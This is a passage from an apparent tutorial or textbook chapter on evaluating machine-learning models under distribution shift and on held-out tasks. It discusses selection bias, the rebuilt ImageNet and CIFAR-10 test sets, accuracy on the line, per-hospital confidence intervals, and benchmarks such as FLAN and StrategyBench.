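The relevant standard deviation is the one between models, because easy slides in a test set raise all 20 scores together and leave the choice unchanged. The models may also really differ at the four test hospitals while being equally good across the country. If so, more slides from those hospitals would not remove the excess, and the team would need more hospitals. The standard deviation can be much larger than 2 points. At the test hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS, it was 6.4 points between seeds, so the best of ten runs would beat the average run by almost 10 points.

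Comparisons between methods have the same problem. If a team tries 20 versions of its own method and one version of the baseline, its method will seem 3.7 points better even if the two are equally good. With five versions of the baseline, it will still seem 1.4 points better. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports beating earlier results by 0.7 points on PACS and 1.8 on the camera traps. Gains this small may be real, but to judge them a reader needs to know how many models the researchers tried and what data they used to choose among them.

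### Rules for using a shifted test set

Before anyone sees a test score, the team writes down the range of settings, the number of training runs, the validation data and the rule for picking the final model. The baseline gets the same number of runs. The hospital team might commit to 20 settings, choose the one with the highest average accuracy at hospitals 5 and 9, and retrain it with five seeds. It would then report all five results at the test hospitals, not only the best one.

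A team should keep several shifted test sets in reserve so that, as with i.i.d. tests, it can use a set for validation after testing on it. The sets should differ in the kind of shift. For example, a method that simply inverts the training frequencies would fail on a second test set with a different pattern of answers.

Researchers should limit the number of times they look at test scores. The limit is easiest to enforce if the evaluator keeps the labels, runs the submitted models and logs every score it gives out. Each score counts as a look, including those from failed runs and from earlier versions of the same project. In the first version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suggest adding random noise to each score before releasing it, a technique from differential privacy that makes it harder to tune a model to the test set.

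**Researchers should disclose every use of knowledge about the shift.** On a version of MNIST with rotated digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled out training on artificially rotated images because rotation is the known difference between domains. They allowed random colour changes and cropping on photographs, where the differences between domains are less well understood. The hospital team can reasonably vary the colours of its training slides to allow for differences in staining. If it adjusted those colours to match slides from scanner Z, the result would no longer support its claim about scanners absent from the training data.

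A team that has already used the test set to choose its model can still publish the score if it labels the result as test-domain selection, reports how many models it scored, and compares the result only with baselines chosen the same way.

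## Reading scores on a shifted test set

A team that follows these rules gets two scores for its model, one from an i.i.d. test and another, usually lower, from the shifted test. If the i.i.d. score reliably predicted the shifted score, nobody would need to collect shifted data. In image classification, the i.i.d. score is often a surprisingly good predictor, at least of which of two models will do better on the shifted test.

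### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

The best-known evidence comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they took new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection used for the original, and two of the researchers did the labelling, which the original makers had paid students to do. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo site Flickr, considered only uploads from about the same period as the original images, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them, as the original makers had. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given category, and at least ten workers judged each image.

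An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it, a rough measure of how easy the image is to recognise. The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate how often workers selected those. For each category, the researchers then picked ten new images with a mix of frequencies similar to that of the originals. The test sets held 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

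Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain. The few changes in the models' ranking were small. The best ImageNet model dropped to third place and the fourth-best rose to first, though both got 72.2% right. None of the other 13 models in the researchers' summary table moved by more than two places.

Later models improved more on the new test images than on the original ones. Each additional point on the original test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Researchers had tuned models on the original images for almost a decade, and if this had made later models overfit more, they would have gained less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could have lowered every model's score on the new images by about the same amount, which this comparison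 would not detect.

### Why the ImageNet scores fell

Recht and colleagues also made two easier ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images. All three sets contain correctly labelled images and differ only in how often workers had selected those images.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
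| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

This choice changes the average score by 14 points. The original images had a frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been about as easy, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that it was harder.

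Ten workers' votes are a noisy measure of how easy an image is. Suppose nine of ten workers select an image. If it comes from ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most confusing pictures, it is probably easy. If it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, the nine votes are more likely to be partly luck. Matching images by votes therefore pairs ImageNet images with Flickr images that are harder on average.

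Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Let the true frequencies follow a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ for ImageNet and $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ for the Flickr pool, and call these $p_1$ and $p_F$. With $n$ workers per image, the frequencies in the matched set follow the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1 + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_F$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, the matched set behaves as if 71% of it came from the intended distribution and 29% from the unfiltered pool. Using more workers reduces the unfiltered share but never eliminates it.

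The researchers then had 40 new workers judge each image. Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Reweighting the new images to match the original frequencies cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes per image are still noisy, so the researchers also modelled the noise, which reduced the drop further, to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. By this estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from images that were harder to recognise. The rest could come from other differences between the test sets or from overfitting.

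So even in a careful copy of a test set, most of a drop in accuracy can come from harder images.

### Kaggle and the case for rankings

Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a cleaner test of overfitting, because nobody has to rebuild a dataset. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Entrants see only their public scores until the deadline, when the private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

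They found little overfitting. Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One of these had a split that was not really i.i.d., and the other four had test sets that were small in some sense. For example, one contained about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the largest competitions, the public and private scores of the top tenth of submissions differed by about one point at most.

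This is consistent with the calculation for the best of 20 equally good models. With 10,000 independent test examples and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard deviation of measured accuracy is only 0.43 points, and the inflation falls from 3.7 points to 0.8. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse. The public and private examples in their study mostly come from the same distribution, so it is not evidence about distribution shift.

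Hardt argues from findings like these that the useful result of a benchmark is its ranking of models rather than their scores. Scores depend on details such as how many workers had to recognise an image, but the ranking often stays the same when those details change. The argument is weakest for models with similar scores. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank because many Kaggle entries have almost the same score, so noise alone can reorder them.

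### Accuracy on the line

The scores on the old and new test sets are related more precisely than a stable ranking requires. Recht and colleagues found that they lie close to a straight line, and that the fit improves after a transformation. With $\Phi$ again as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) + v$$

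where $a_{\text{orig}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$ are a model's accuracies on the two test sets, and $u$ and $v$ are the same for all models. The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. An improvement from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for about eleven times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

Miller, Taori and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021. Miller's thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), describes the full study, which covered more than 100,000 models and 60 shifts in images and text. In most cases one line fitted models with different designs, settings and amounts of training data. The thesis also includes new test sets for SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. All kinds of models lost accuracy when the passages came from other sources, but their scores again followed a precise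 line.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they do not claim it is the true explanation. Give each model $j$ a skill $s_j$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and let the model be right with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$. If difficulty in test set $k$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, the model's accuracy there is

$$a_{j,k} = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2 + 1}}\right)$$

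Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both test sets and eliminating $s_j$ gives the line, with

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

If difficulty varies equally in both test sets, $u$ is 1 and $v$ depends only on how much harder the new images are on average. The important assumption is that a single number describes how good a model is, and that this number is the same for both test sets.

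An evaluator still needs labelled data from the new distribution to find $u$ and $v$, so the line can't forecast scores on a distribution that nobody has tested. Once a few models have scores on both test sets, the line gives a reasonable forecast for the next model.

### Effective robustness

A model that does better than the line predicts may have learned something that others have not. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the difference effective robustness. Using the line above, it is

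$$\rho = a_{\text{new}} - \Phi\big(u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) + v\big)$$

The best CIFAR-10 model in Recht and colleagues' experiment scored 98.4% on the original test set and 95.5% on the new one. They fitted a straight line to the untransformed accuracies, $a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$, which predicts 93.6% for this model. The model therefore seems to have 1.9 points of effective robustness.

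The advantage disappears on the transformed scale. A line through the other six CIFAR-10 models in the summary table has $u = 1.006$ and $v = -0.458$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.984) = 2.144$, the line predicts $\Phi(1.006 \times 2.144 - 0.458) = \Phi(1.699)$, or 95.5%, which matches the model's actual score.

| Original test | New test | Predicted without the transformation | Predicted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
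| 98.4% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 95.5% |
| 95.9% | 89.7% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| 85.6% | 73.1% | 72.0% | 72.9% |

Six models are too few for a precise fit, but the example shows how a poorly fitting line can make a model look robust when it isn't. The same thing happens at the low end of the scale. The untransformed ImageNet line predicts 18.8% for a method that predates deep learning and had the lowest original accuracy in the table. The method scored 24.1%, so it would seem the most robust of the ImageNet models listed. Anyone who reports effective robustness should therefore plot the baseline models and check the fit near the model in question. With 2,000 test images, sampling error alone is about a point at this accuracy.

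Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods meant to improve robustness did not improve it on natural shifts. Recht and colleagues had already found one such case: a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input fell almost exactly on the line. The main exception Taori and colleagues found was training on larger and more varied data, which sometimes helped, although the training data of a web-trained model may already include examples from the "new" distribution.

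A weak model can have high effective robustness, meaning that it lies well above the line, and still be less accurate on the new data than a strong model that lies on the line.

### When better i.i.d. scores mean worse shifted scores

The toy example of bobcats and coyotes shows how the line can slope the other way. Suppose a model goes by the background in a share $w$ of pictures and by the animal in the rest, where it is right with probability $a$. The background matches the animal in 90% of the original pictures and 10% of the pictures from the reversed region, so

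$$a_{\text{orig}} = 0.9w + a(1-w), \qquad a_{\text{new}} = 0.1w + a(1-w)$$

If models differ only in how well they recognise animals, the two scores rise together. With $w = 0.2$, raising $a$ from 70% to 90% lifts the original score from 74% to 90% and the new one from 58% to 74%. If models differ only in how much they use the background, the scores move in opposite directions. With $a = 0.85$, going from $w = 0$ to $w = 1$ raises the original score from 85% to 90% and lowers the new one from 85% to 10%. The shift is the same in both cases, so whether the scores rise together depends on how the models differ.

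Teney, Lin and colleagues found such inverse patterns on real datasets, including the tumour slides of Camelyon17-WILDS, where Miller and colleagues had found only a weak relation. Teney's group argues that earlier surveys could have missed the pattern because of the models they included. A researcher who keeps only the models with the best i.i.d. scores will not see those that have lower i.i.d. accuracy but do better on shifted data.

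Wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect, as Sanyal and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024). A model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, only by relying on irrelevant details. This may barely lower its accuracy on an i.i.d. test, but it can cause many errors when those details change. More training data did not fix the problem and sometimes made it worse. A team with noisy labels therefore has extra reason not to assume that its best i.i.d. model is also its best model on shifted data.

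A rising line can also hide a group of examples on which models with higher i.i.d. accuracy do worse. Suppose 80% of a shifted test set consists of ordinary pictures and 20% of pictures with misleading backgrounds. A new model raises accuracy on the ordinary pictures from 80% to 86% and lowers it on the others from 60% to 50%. Average accuracy still rises, from 76% to 78.8%. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the shifted test set. A search like this can turn up chance patterns, so an evaluator should confirm the group on models that were not used to find it.

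The line is most useful when the new data are mainly harder or easier versions of the old, and when the models range widely in accuracy. It is least useful when some models get their i.i.d. scores by using a shortcut that fails on the new data. It also helps little in choosing among models with similar i.i.d. scores, such as D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models, whose scores spanned only one point.

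### Other measures that fail to carry over

Some researchers try to predict how well a model will generalise from properties they can compute before testing it, such as the size of its weights or its sharpness, which is how quickly the training error rises when the weights change slightly. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) checked whether measures that work on an i.i.d. test also work on altered images. They trained three kinds of small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with many settings, then tested them on ordinary images and on versions with corruptions such as noise and blur.

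To compare two rankings fairly, the study varied one setting at a time and counted how often a measure put a pair of models in the right order. A measure's success on ordinary images did not reliably predict its success on altered ones. Measures of sharpness and of how strongly the output reacts to small input changes were among the best for choosing a model. But results depended on the network design, and no family of measures was reliable in every case.

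The study covers only artificial changes to small images, and it ranks models by the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. As Nakai and colleagues point out, a small gap can also mean that a model has low accuracy on both. Their result is a good reason to revalidate a measure for each kind of shift, but it doesn't show which measure to use for new hospitals or cameras.

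### Telling a shift from a harder test

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues recommend a matched comparison that changes only the training data, which separates the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the test data. This requires retraining the model, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial one. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs only the scores of several models.

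Their benchmark asks models that handle both images and text whether a picture contains a certain object. To find unusual cases, Lin and colleagues picked pairs of picture and object that two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, both matched poorly. A sceptic could say that this procedure simply collects hard pictures. The researchers answered by comparing which models had trouble with which pictures:

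1. They ran an object detector on COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and gathered the objects it found hardest to classify. This was their hard set.
2. They scored nine models on ordinary pictures, on the hard set and on the COCO part of OODBench, and computed how much each model's accuracy dropped.
3. They drew 1,000 further hard sets of 500 examples each by the same rule. For each one, they correlated the nine drops with those on the original hard set.
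4. They did the same for the nine drops on OODBench.

All 1,000 hard sets had correlations above 0.9, so a model that struggled with one struggled with the others. OODBench had a correlation of −0.65. Four of the nine models show the contrast:

| Model | Drop on hard pictures | Drop on OODBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6.0 points | 25.1 points |
| InternVL2-8B | 7.7 points | 27.7 points |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 30.4 points | 16.1 points |
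| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 33.2 points | 15.5 points |

The drops on OODBench also varied less between models than those on any of the 1,000 hard sets. Only 206 of the 5,079 COCO pairs in OODBench (about 4%) were also in the hard set.

This is good evidence that OODBench is not just another sample of the pictures the detector did poorly on, but weaker evidence that its pictures come from a different distribution than the models' training data. All the hard sets came from one detector and one rule, so they were bound to resemble one another. Pictures that are hard for another reason, such as having objects that are tiny or at the edge of the frame, might also produce a different pattern of drops. A stronger test would compare OODBench with hard sets from several detectors and rules to check whether its pattern still differs from theirs.

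Testing people is another useful check, since they should also struggle with images that contain too little information. Recht and colleagues tested people on the images from the original and new CIFAR-10 test sets that were hardest for models. People did about as well on the new images as on the original ones, which suggests that the new images were harder only for the models.

### Five hospitals and 10,000 images

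Suppose a tumour detector is tested on 2,000 images from each of five new hospitals and gets 91%, 88%, 85%, 79% and 62% right. The average is 81%. If someone treats the 10,000 images as independent, the 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{10{,}000}} = 0.8 \text{ points}$$

This margin would be right if the images were a random sample from all hospitals. But images from one hospital share its scanner, stain and patients, so, as with the camera traps, the independent observations are the places and not the images. The team has only five, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. With five observations, the multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution is 2.78, and the margin is

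$$2.78 \times \frac{11.5}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 14 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for average accuracy across hospitals is therefore about 67% to 95%, not 80% to 82%. The 10,000 images provide about as much information about that average as 58 images from 58 different hospitals would.

Testing on more images from the same hospitals would barely reduce the margin. Sampling error within the hospitals contributes less than 1% of the variance of the average, and nearly all the rest comes from differences between hospitals. If those differences stayed the same size, testing on ten hospitals would reduce the margin to 8 points, and testing on twenty would reduce it to 5.

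The calculation assumes that the five hospitals are a random sample and that accuracy is roughly normally distributed across hospitals. The score of 62% makes the second assumption doubtful. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need that assumption, but it gives a margin of 61 points, which is too wide to be useful. The interval is also only for the average accuracy across hospitals. Under the same assumptions, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital extends 35 points either side of 81%, so the model could get fewer than half of that hospital's images right.

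The five hospitals can still be enough to compare two models. Suppose another model scores 92%, 90%, 86%, 82% and 67% at the same hospitals. It leads the first model by 1, 2, 1, 3 and 5 points, an average of 2.4 with a margin of error of 2.1. The second model is probably better on average, although neither model's average accuracy is known to within 10 points. Difficulty that affects both models cancels out in the comparison, which is one reason rankings are more stable than scores.

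### What to report

For the original model, a complete report could contain these results:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| I.i.d. score | 92% on held-back images from the training hospitals |
| Shifted score, with an interval over domains | 81% on average at five new hospitals (95% interval 67% to 95%) |
| Score in each domain, with the worst one marked | 91%, 88%, 85%, 79% and **62%** |
| Matched comparison | 87% on the same test images after adding other images from the new hospitals to the training data |

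The team should report both main scores for the same trained model, so that the 11-point drop describes that model. The matched comparison shows that at least 6 of those points are due to the shift, apart from sampling error. The team should also report an interval for this comparison, computed from the five differences between the two models.

The worst score can mislead, because the lowest of many noisy scores will be low even if all domains are equally difficult. With 2,000 images, the margin of error around 62% is about 2 points, so the problem at that hospital is real. With 50 images it would be 13 points, and the team would need more data before singling out the hospital.

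Breaking the matched comparison down by hospital is also useful. If the retrained model does much better at the worst hospital, the original model did poorly there because it lacked training images from that hospital. If the retrained model still gets only about 62% right there, the team should look for poor slides or wrong labels before collecting more training data.

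## Testing on tasks held out of training

To find out whether a model can do a task it did not learn in training, an evaluator has to hold out whole tasks, not just examples. For instance, an evaluator can test whether a model trained to name the animals in camera-trap pictures can count them, by giving it an instruction such as "Say how many animals are in this picture" or a few pictures with the right counts. Researchers call a test zero-shot if the model gets only an instruction and few-shot if it gets a few worked examples. Each held-out task yields one score, and their average estimates how well the model will do on another task of the same kind.

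### Grouping tasks before splitting them

Holding out a dataset doesn't necessarily hold out its task. If a model is trained on one collection of sentence pairs labelled for inference, testing it on a second collection doesn't test it on a new task. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) therefore sorted 62 language datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. To test a model on inference, they left every inference dataset out of its training. They also left out the paraphrase cluster, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one follows from the other. They had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested.

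Software can help group tasks. In *StrategyBench*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) represented each of 44 reasoning tasks by its examples, output format and description, and clustered the representations automatically. People then corrected the clusters, because tasks with similar wording may need different methods. The six resulting categories were numerical, logic, language, spatial, procedural and induction.

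Tasks in different groups may still share material, such as Wikipedia passages, photographs, prompt wording or answer options. A model could then do better on a test task because it saw that material in training. The evaluator should search for sources that appear in both the training and test tasks. Rewording the test instructions is a simple way to check whether the model relies on a familiar format, since a model that can do the task should do about as well with the new wording.

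### FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

Wei and colleagues studied instruction tuning, or fine-tuning a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset and trained a 137-billion-parameter Google model on the combined datasets, naming the result FLAN. On task clusters held out of the tuning, FLAN beat the untuned model on most datasets. It also beat OpenAI's larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with both models working zero-shot.

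For that count, Wei and colleagues picked the template that scored best on labelled development examples from the held-out task. FLAN was not given these examples, but using them to choose the template was a mild form of test-domain selection. The paper also reports the average over templates, which is the better estimate for someone who writes one instruction and has no labels to check it with.

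Tuning helped FLAN less on commonsense reasoning and coreference (working out what a word such as "it" refers to), improving results on only three of seven tasks. Many of the seven ask the model to finish a sentence, which it had already learned to do in pretraining.

In further experiments, the researchers held out three clusters and varied the training. Average performance rose as they added training clusters, up to the maximum of seven, though sentiment analysis contributed little. Training on the same data without instructions worked much worse. Tuning lowered performance on held-out tasks for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, perhaps because learning about 40 training tasks used up their capacity.

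That threshold does not hold for every design. In 2021, Sanh and colleagues built T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, from Google's T5. They held out four kinds of task, including inference and coreference, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets.

Super-NaturalInstructions, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues released in 2022, extended the design to 1,616 tasks of 76 types and reserved whole types for testing. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on the other types beat OpenAI's much larger InstructGPT by more than 9 points. Some of that lead may be because the smaller model, unlike InstructGPT, had been trained on the collection's instruction format.

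### Why a current model has no clean list of unseen tasks

These researchers could say which tasks were new because they controlled the tuning data, but they controlled only the last stage of training. FLAN's pretraining data included web documents, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may have contained test examples, though they found no sign that this affected the results much.

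It is much harder to tell which tasks were held out of training for a general-purpose model of 2026. If training on more kinds of task improves performance on new ones, a developer who wants the best product has good reason to train on every task available, including those that earlier researchers held out. The leading developers do not publish complete lists of their training data, and people use the models for so many purposes that the data may include almost any familiar task. Holding out a task properly would mean removing it from the pretraining data as well and training the model again.

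An outsider can therefore only assume that a task is unseen. The alternatives are to check for contamination, to invent tasks for the test, or to fine-tune an open model and claim only that the tasks are new relative to that fine-tuning.

### When the ranking of methods changes

Held-out tasks can come from the same distribution as the training tasks or from a different one. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) showed that this choice can change which method looks best in meta-learning, where a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

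The miniImageNet benchmark is a standard test of meta-learning. In its usual form, each task is to sort photographs into five classes after seeing five examples of each. The training tasks use 64 classes and the test tasks use 20 others. The training and test tasks are therefore not i.i.d., though many researchers treated them as if they were. If both sets of tasks came from a single pool of 100 classes, each class would have a 5% chance of appearing in any given task. The chance that a particular class would be missing from 1,000 training tasks is $0.95^{1000}$, or less than one in $10^{22}$, so the 20 test classes must have been held out deliberately.

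Setlur and colleagues therefore built tests in which new tasks come from the training distribution. In one, each task is to read a different person's handwriting, and they divided about 3,500 writers at random between training and testing. In another, each simulated shopper likes shoes with two particular attributes, and the model has to recognise those shoes. The test shoppers' pairs of attributes came from the same 36 attributes as the training pairs. A second version used attributes absent from training.

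The comparison covered four methods. Prototypical networks average the features of each class's examples and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. Two other methods fit a small classifier to the features, one using ridge regression and the other using a support vector machine (SVM). FOMAML adjusts the network itself with a few steps of training.

| Method | Handwriting, new writers | Shoes, same attributes | Shoes, held-out attributes | miniImageNet, held-out classes |
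|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 94.7% | 86.6% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Ridge regression | 94.7% | 85.6% | 73.5% | 77.2% |
| SVM | 94.2% | 85.1% | 72.8% | 77.7% |
| FOMAML | not applicable | 80.1% | 68.1% | 76.0% |

Prototypical networks led or tied on handwriting and shoes but came third on the miniImageNet photographs, where the SVM was best. That difference could have come from the kind of image rather than the held-out classes, so Setlur and colleagues also tested the photograph models on new images of the 64 training classes. The four methods then ranked as they had on the other tests of familiar task distributions, which suggests that holding out the classes changed the ranking, at least on photographs.

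On shoes, holding out attributes lowered every method's score by about 12 points but did not change their ranking. A team choosing a method should test it on the kind of new task it will face in use. For example, a keyboard maker whose new customers resemble its old ones needs to test on new tasks from the same distribution, while a museum that keeps adding new kinds of object needs to test on held-out classes.

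### Holding out an entire family of tasks

The tasks in miniImageNet are all image classification, but *Meta Omnium* (Bohdal, Tian and colleagues, 2023) holds out a whole family of tasks. The benchmark has 21 image datasets. Models train on classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object) and locating keypoints such as an animal's joints. The held-out family is regression, which here mostly means predicting the angle of an object. The model gets a new output layer and 5 to 25 examples of each new problem.

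Bohdal and colleagues ranked nine methods on four regression datasets. MAML, the full version of FOMAML, had the best average rank at 3.3, and prototypical networks and a ridge-regression method tied at 3.5. Training a network from scratch on the few examples came last at 8.5, so practice on other families seemed to help.

In several cases, the results were no better than predicting the average answer for every image. The ranks alone would not have shown this, because some method always comes first. Any test on new tasks should include such a trivial baseline.

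Even this family was not entirely new. Locating a keypoint also means predicting numbers, and Bohdal and colleagues treat it as a regression problem when they build their models. One of the held-out datasets involves predicting an object's position, which is close to locating a keypoint. The angle datasets are a better test of how the models handle a new task.

### Graded splits in StrategyBench

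A benchmark can offer several levels of novelty. StrategyBench draws on BIG-Bench, a public collection of tasks for language models. Tan and colleagues started with 108 tasks and kept 44 that have checkable answers and rules a model could work out from a few examples. A companion paper that shares some authors, *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes splits that hold out subtasks, tasks or whole categories.

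To measure how far apart the levels are, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on a model's few-shot accuracy on the training tasks, then used it to predict the model's accuracy on the held-out tasks. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain.

| What is held out | Number held out | $R^2$ of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of the training subtasks | none | 0.91 | 3.1 points |
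| Subtasks | 28 | 0.68 | 6.2 points |
| Tasks | 19 | 0.38 | 9.4 points |
| Categories | 7 | 0.15 | 12.8 points |

These figures, which are not task scores, show that accuracy on the training tasks predicts accuracy well on new examples of those tasks but hardly at all on a new category, so an evaluator who wants to know about a new category has to test on one.

Wang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write a general rule from three worked examples. A second copy of the model then applied the rule to new questions. Most of the benefit did not transfer to held-out tasks. Before this training, the same model, answering directly from the examples, scored 29.3% on familiar tasks and 53.3% on held-out ones. The trained system scored 64.7% and 63.0%, a gain of about 35 points on familiar tasks and 10 on held-out ones. The final scores alone would suggest almost perfect transfer,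 because they don't show that the held-out tasks were much easier for the model to begin with.

The task lists are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues single out five task types as examples of success on new tasks, but four of them, including elementary mathematics and Boolean expressions, appear in their own list of training subtasks. They also count seven held-out categories, while Tan and colleagues divide the benchmark into only six. The splits are a good idea, but anyone who uses them should compare the lists of tasks first.

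### Scoring how fast a model learns

A final score on a new task does not show how many examples the model needed. Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, proposed a score that does. The model predicts the label of each example after learning only from the earlier ones, and the evaluator adds up its surprise at the correct labels. For $N$ examples with $K$ possible labels, the total is

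$$L = \log_2 K - \sum_{i=2}^{N} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i, \hat\theta_{i-1})$$

Here $\hat\theta_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ examples, and $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label $y_i$. The first label takes $\log_2 K$ bits because the model has nothing to learn from yet. The total, where lower is better, is called the code length because it is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has the inputs and the same learning program.

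Suppose two learners face 1,000 examples with two equally common labels. Both end up right 90% of the time, and both then give their chosen answer a probability of 90%. The fast learner guesses on the first 100 examples and the slow one on the first 500. Each guess costs 1 bit. After that, the average cost of a label is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

| Learner | Cost while guessing | Cost afterwards | Code length |
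|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 bits | 900 × 0.469 = 422 bits | 522 bits |
| Slow | 500 bits | 500 × 0.469 = 234 bits | 734 bits |

Final accuracy is the same, but the code lengths differ by 212 bits.

Code length also depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the fast learner were still right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident, its code length would be 998 bits, about the same as guessing throughout. An evaluator who cares only about how fast a model learns should also plot accuracy against the number of examples. Code length also depends on the order of the examples, and computing it requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

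Yogatama and colleagues compared ordinary BERT with a BERT that had first trained on other labelled language datasets, testing both on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages. They retrained the models after each block of 10,000 examples because retraining after every example would take too long. The final F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, were almost equal at 86.5 and 87.1, but the code lengths were 102,400 and 31,700 bits respectively.

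Much of that difference came from the first block. Ordinary BERT had an untrained output layer, so Yogatama and colleagues treated its predictions on that block as guesses. The other model had already been trained on two other sets of questions about passages, and it scored 62.9 before it saw any SQuAD examples. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, SQuAD would not have counted as a new task for that model.

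### From SQuAD to other question-answering datasets

Yogatama and colleagues also asked whether a model trained on SQuAD had learned to answer questions in general or only those in SQuAD. They tested it on four other datasets in a question-answering format, without further training. They separately trained a BERT model on SQuAD, those four datasets, and two inference datasets together, which gives a rough version of the matched comparison that Koh and colleagues recommend.

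| Test dataset | F1 after training on SQuAD only | F1 after training on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL (who did what in a sentence) | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE (facts about a person or thing) | 55.3 | 88.2 |

Yogatama and colleagues conclude that there is "a substantial gap between learning a task and learning a dataset". The second column of scores supports this for TriviaQA and QA-ZRE, where a model of the same design gained more than 30 points from suitable training data, but not for QuAC. The model trained on SQuAD scored 30 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD, but training on QuAC itself recovered only 4 of those points, so most of the drop probably reflects harder questions.

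### How many tasks a test really has

Deciding whether QuAC is a new task or a new dataset for an old task requires judgment. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their task clusters are partly subjective, and a different grouping would change which scores count as results on unseen tasks. Counting animals would be a new task for a model trained to name them, but this would be less clear if its training had included the question "Is there more than one animal?"

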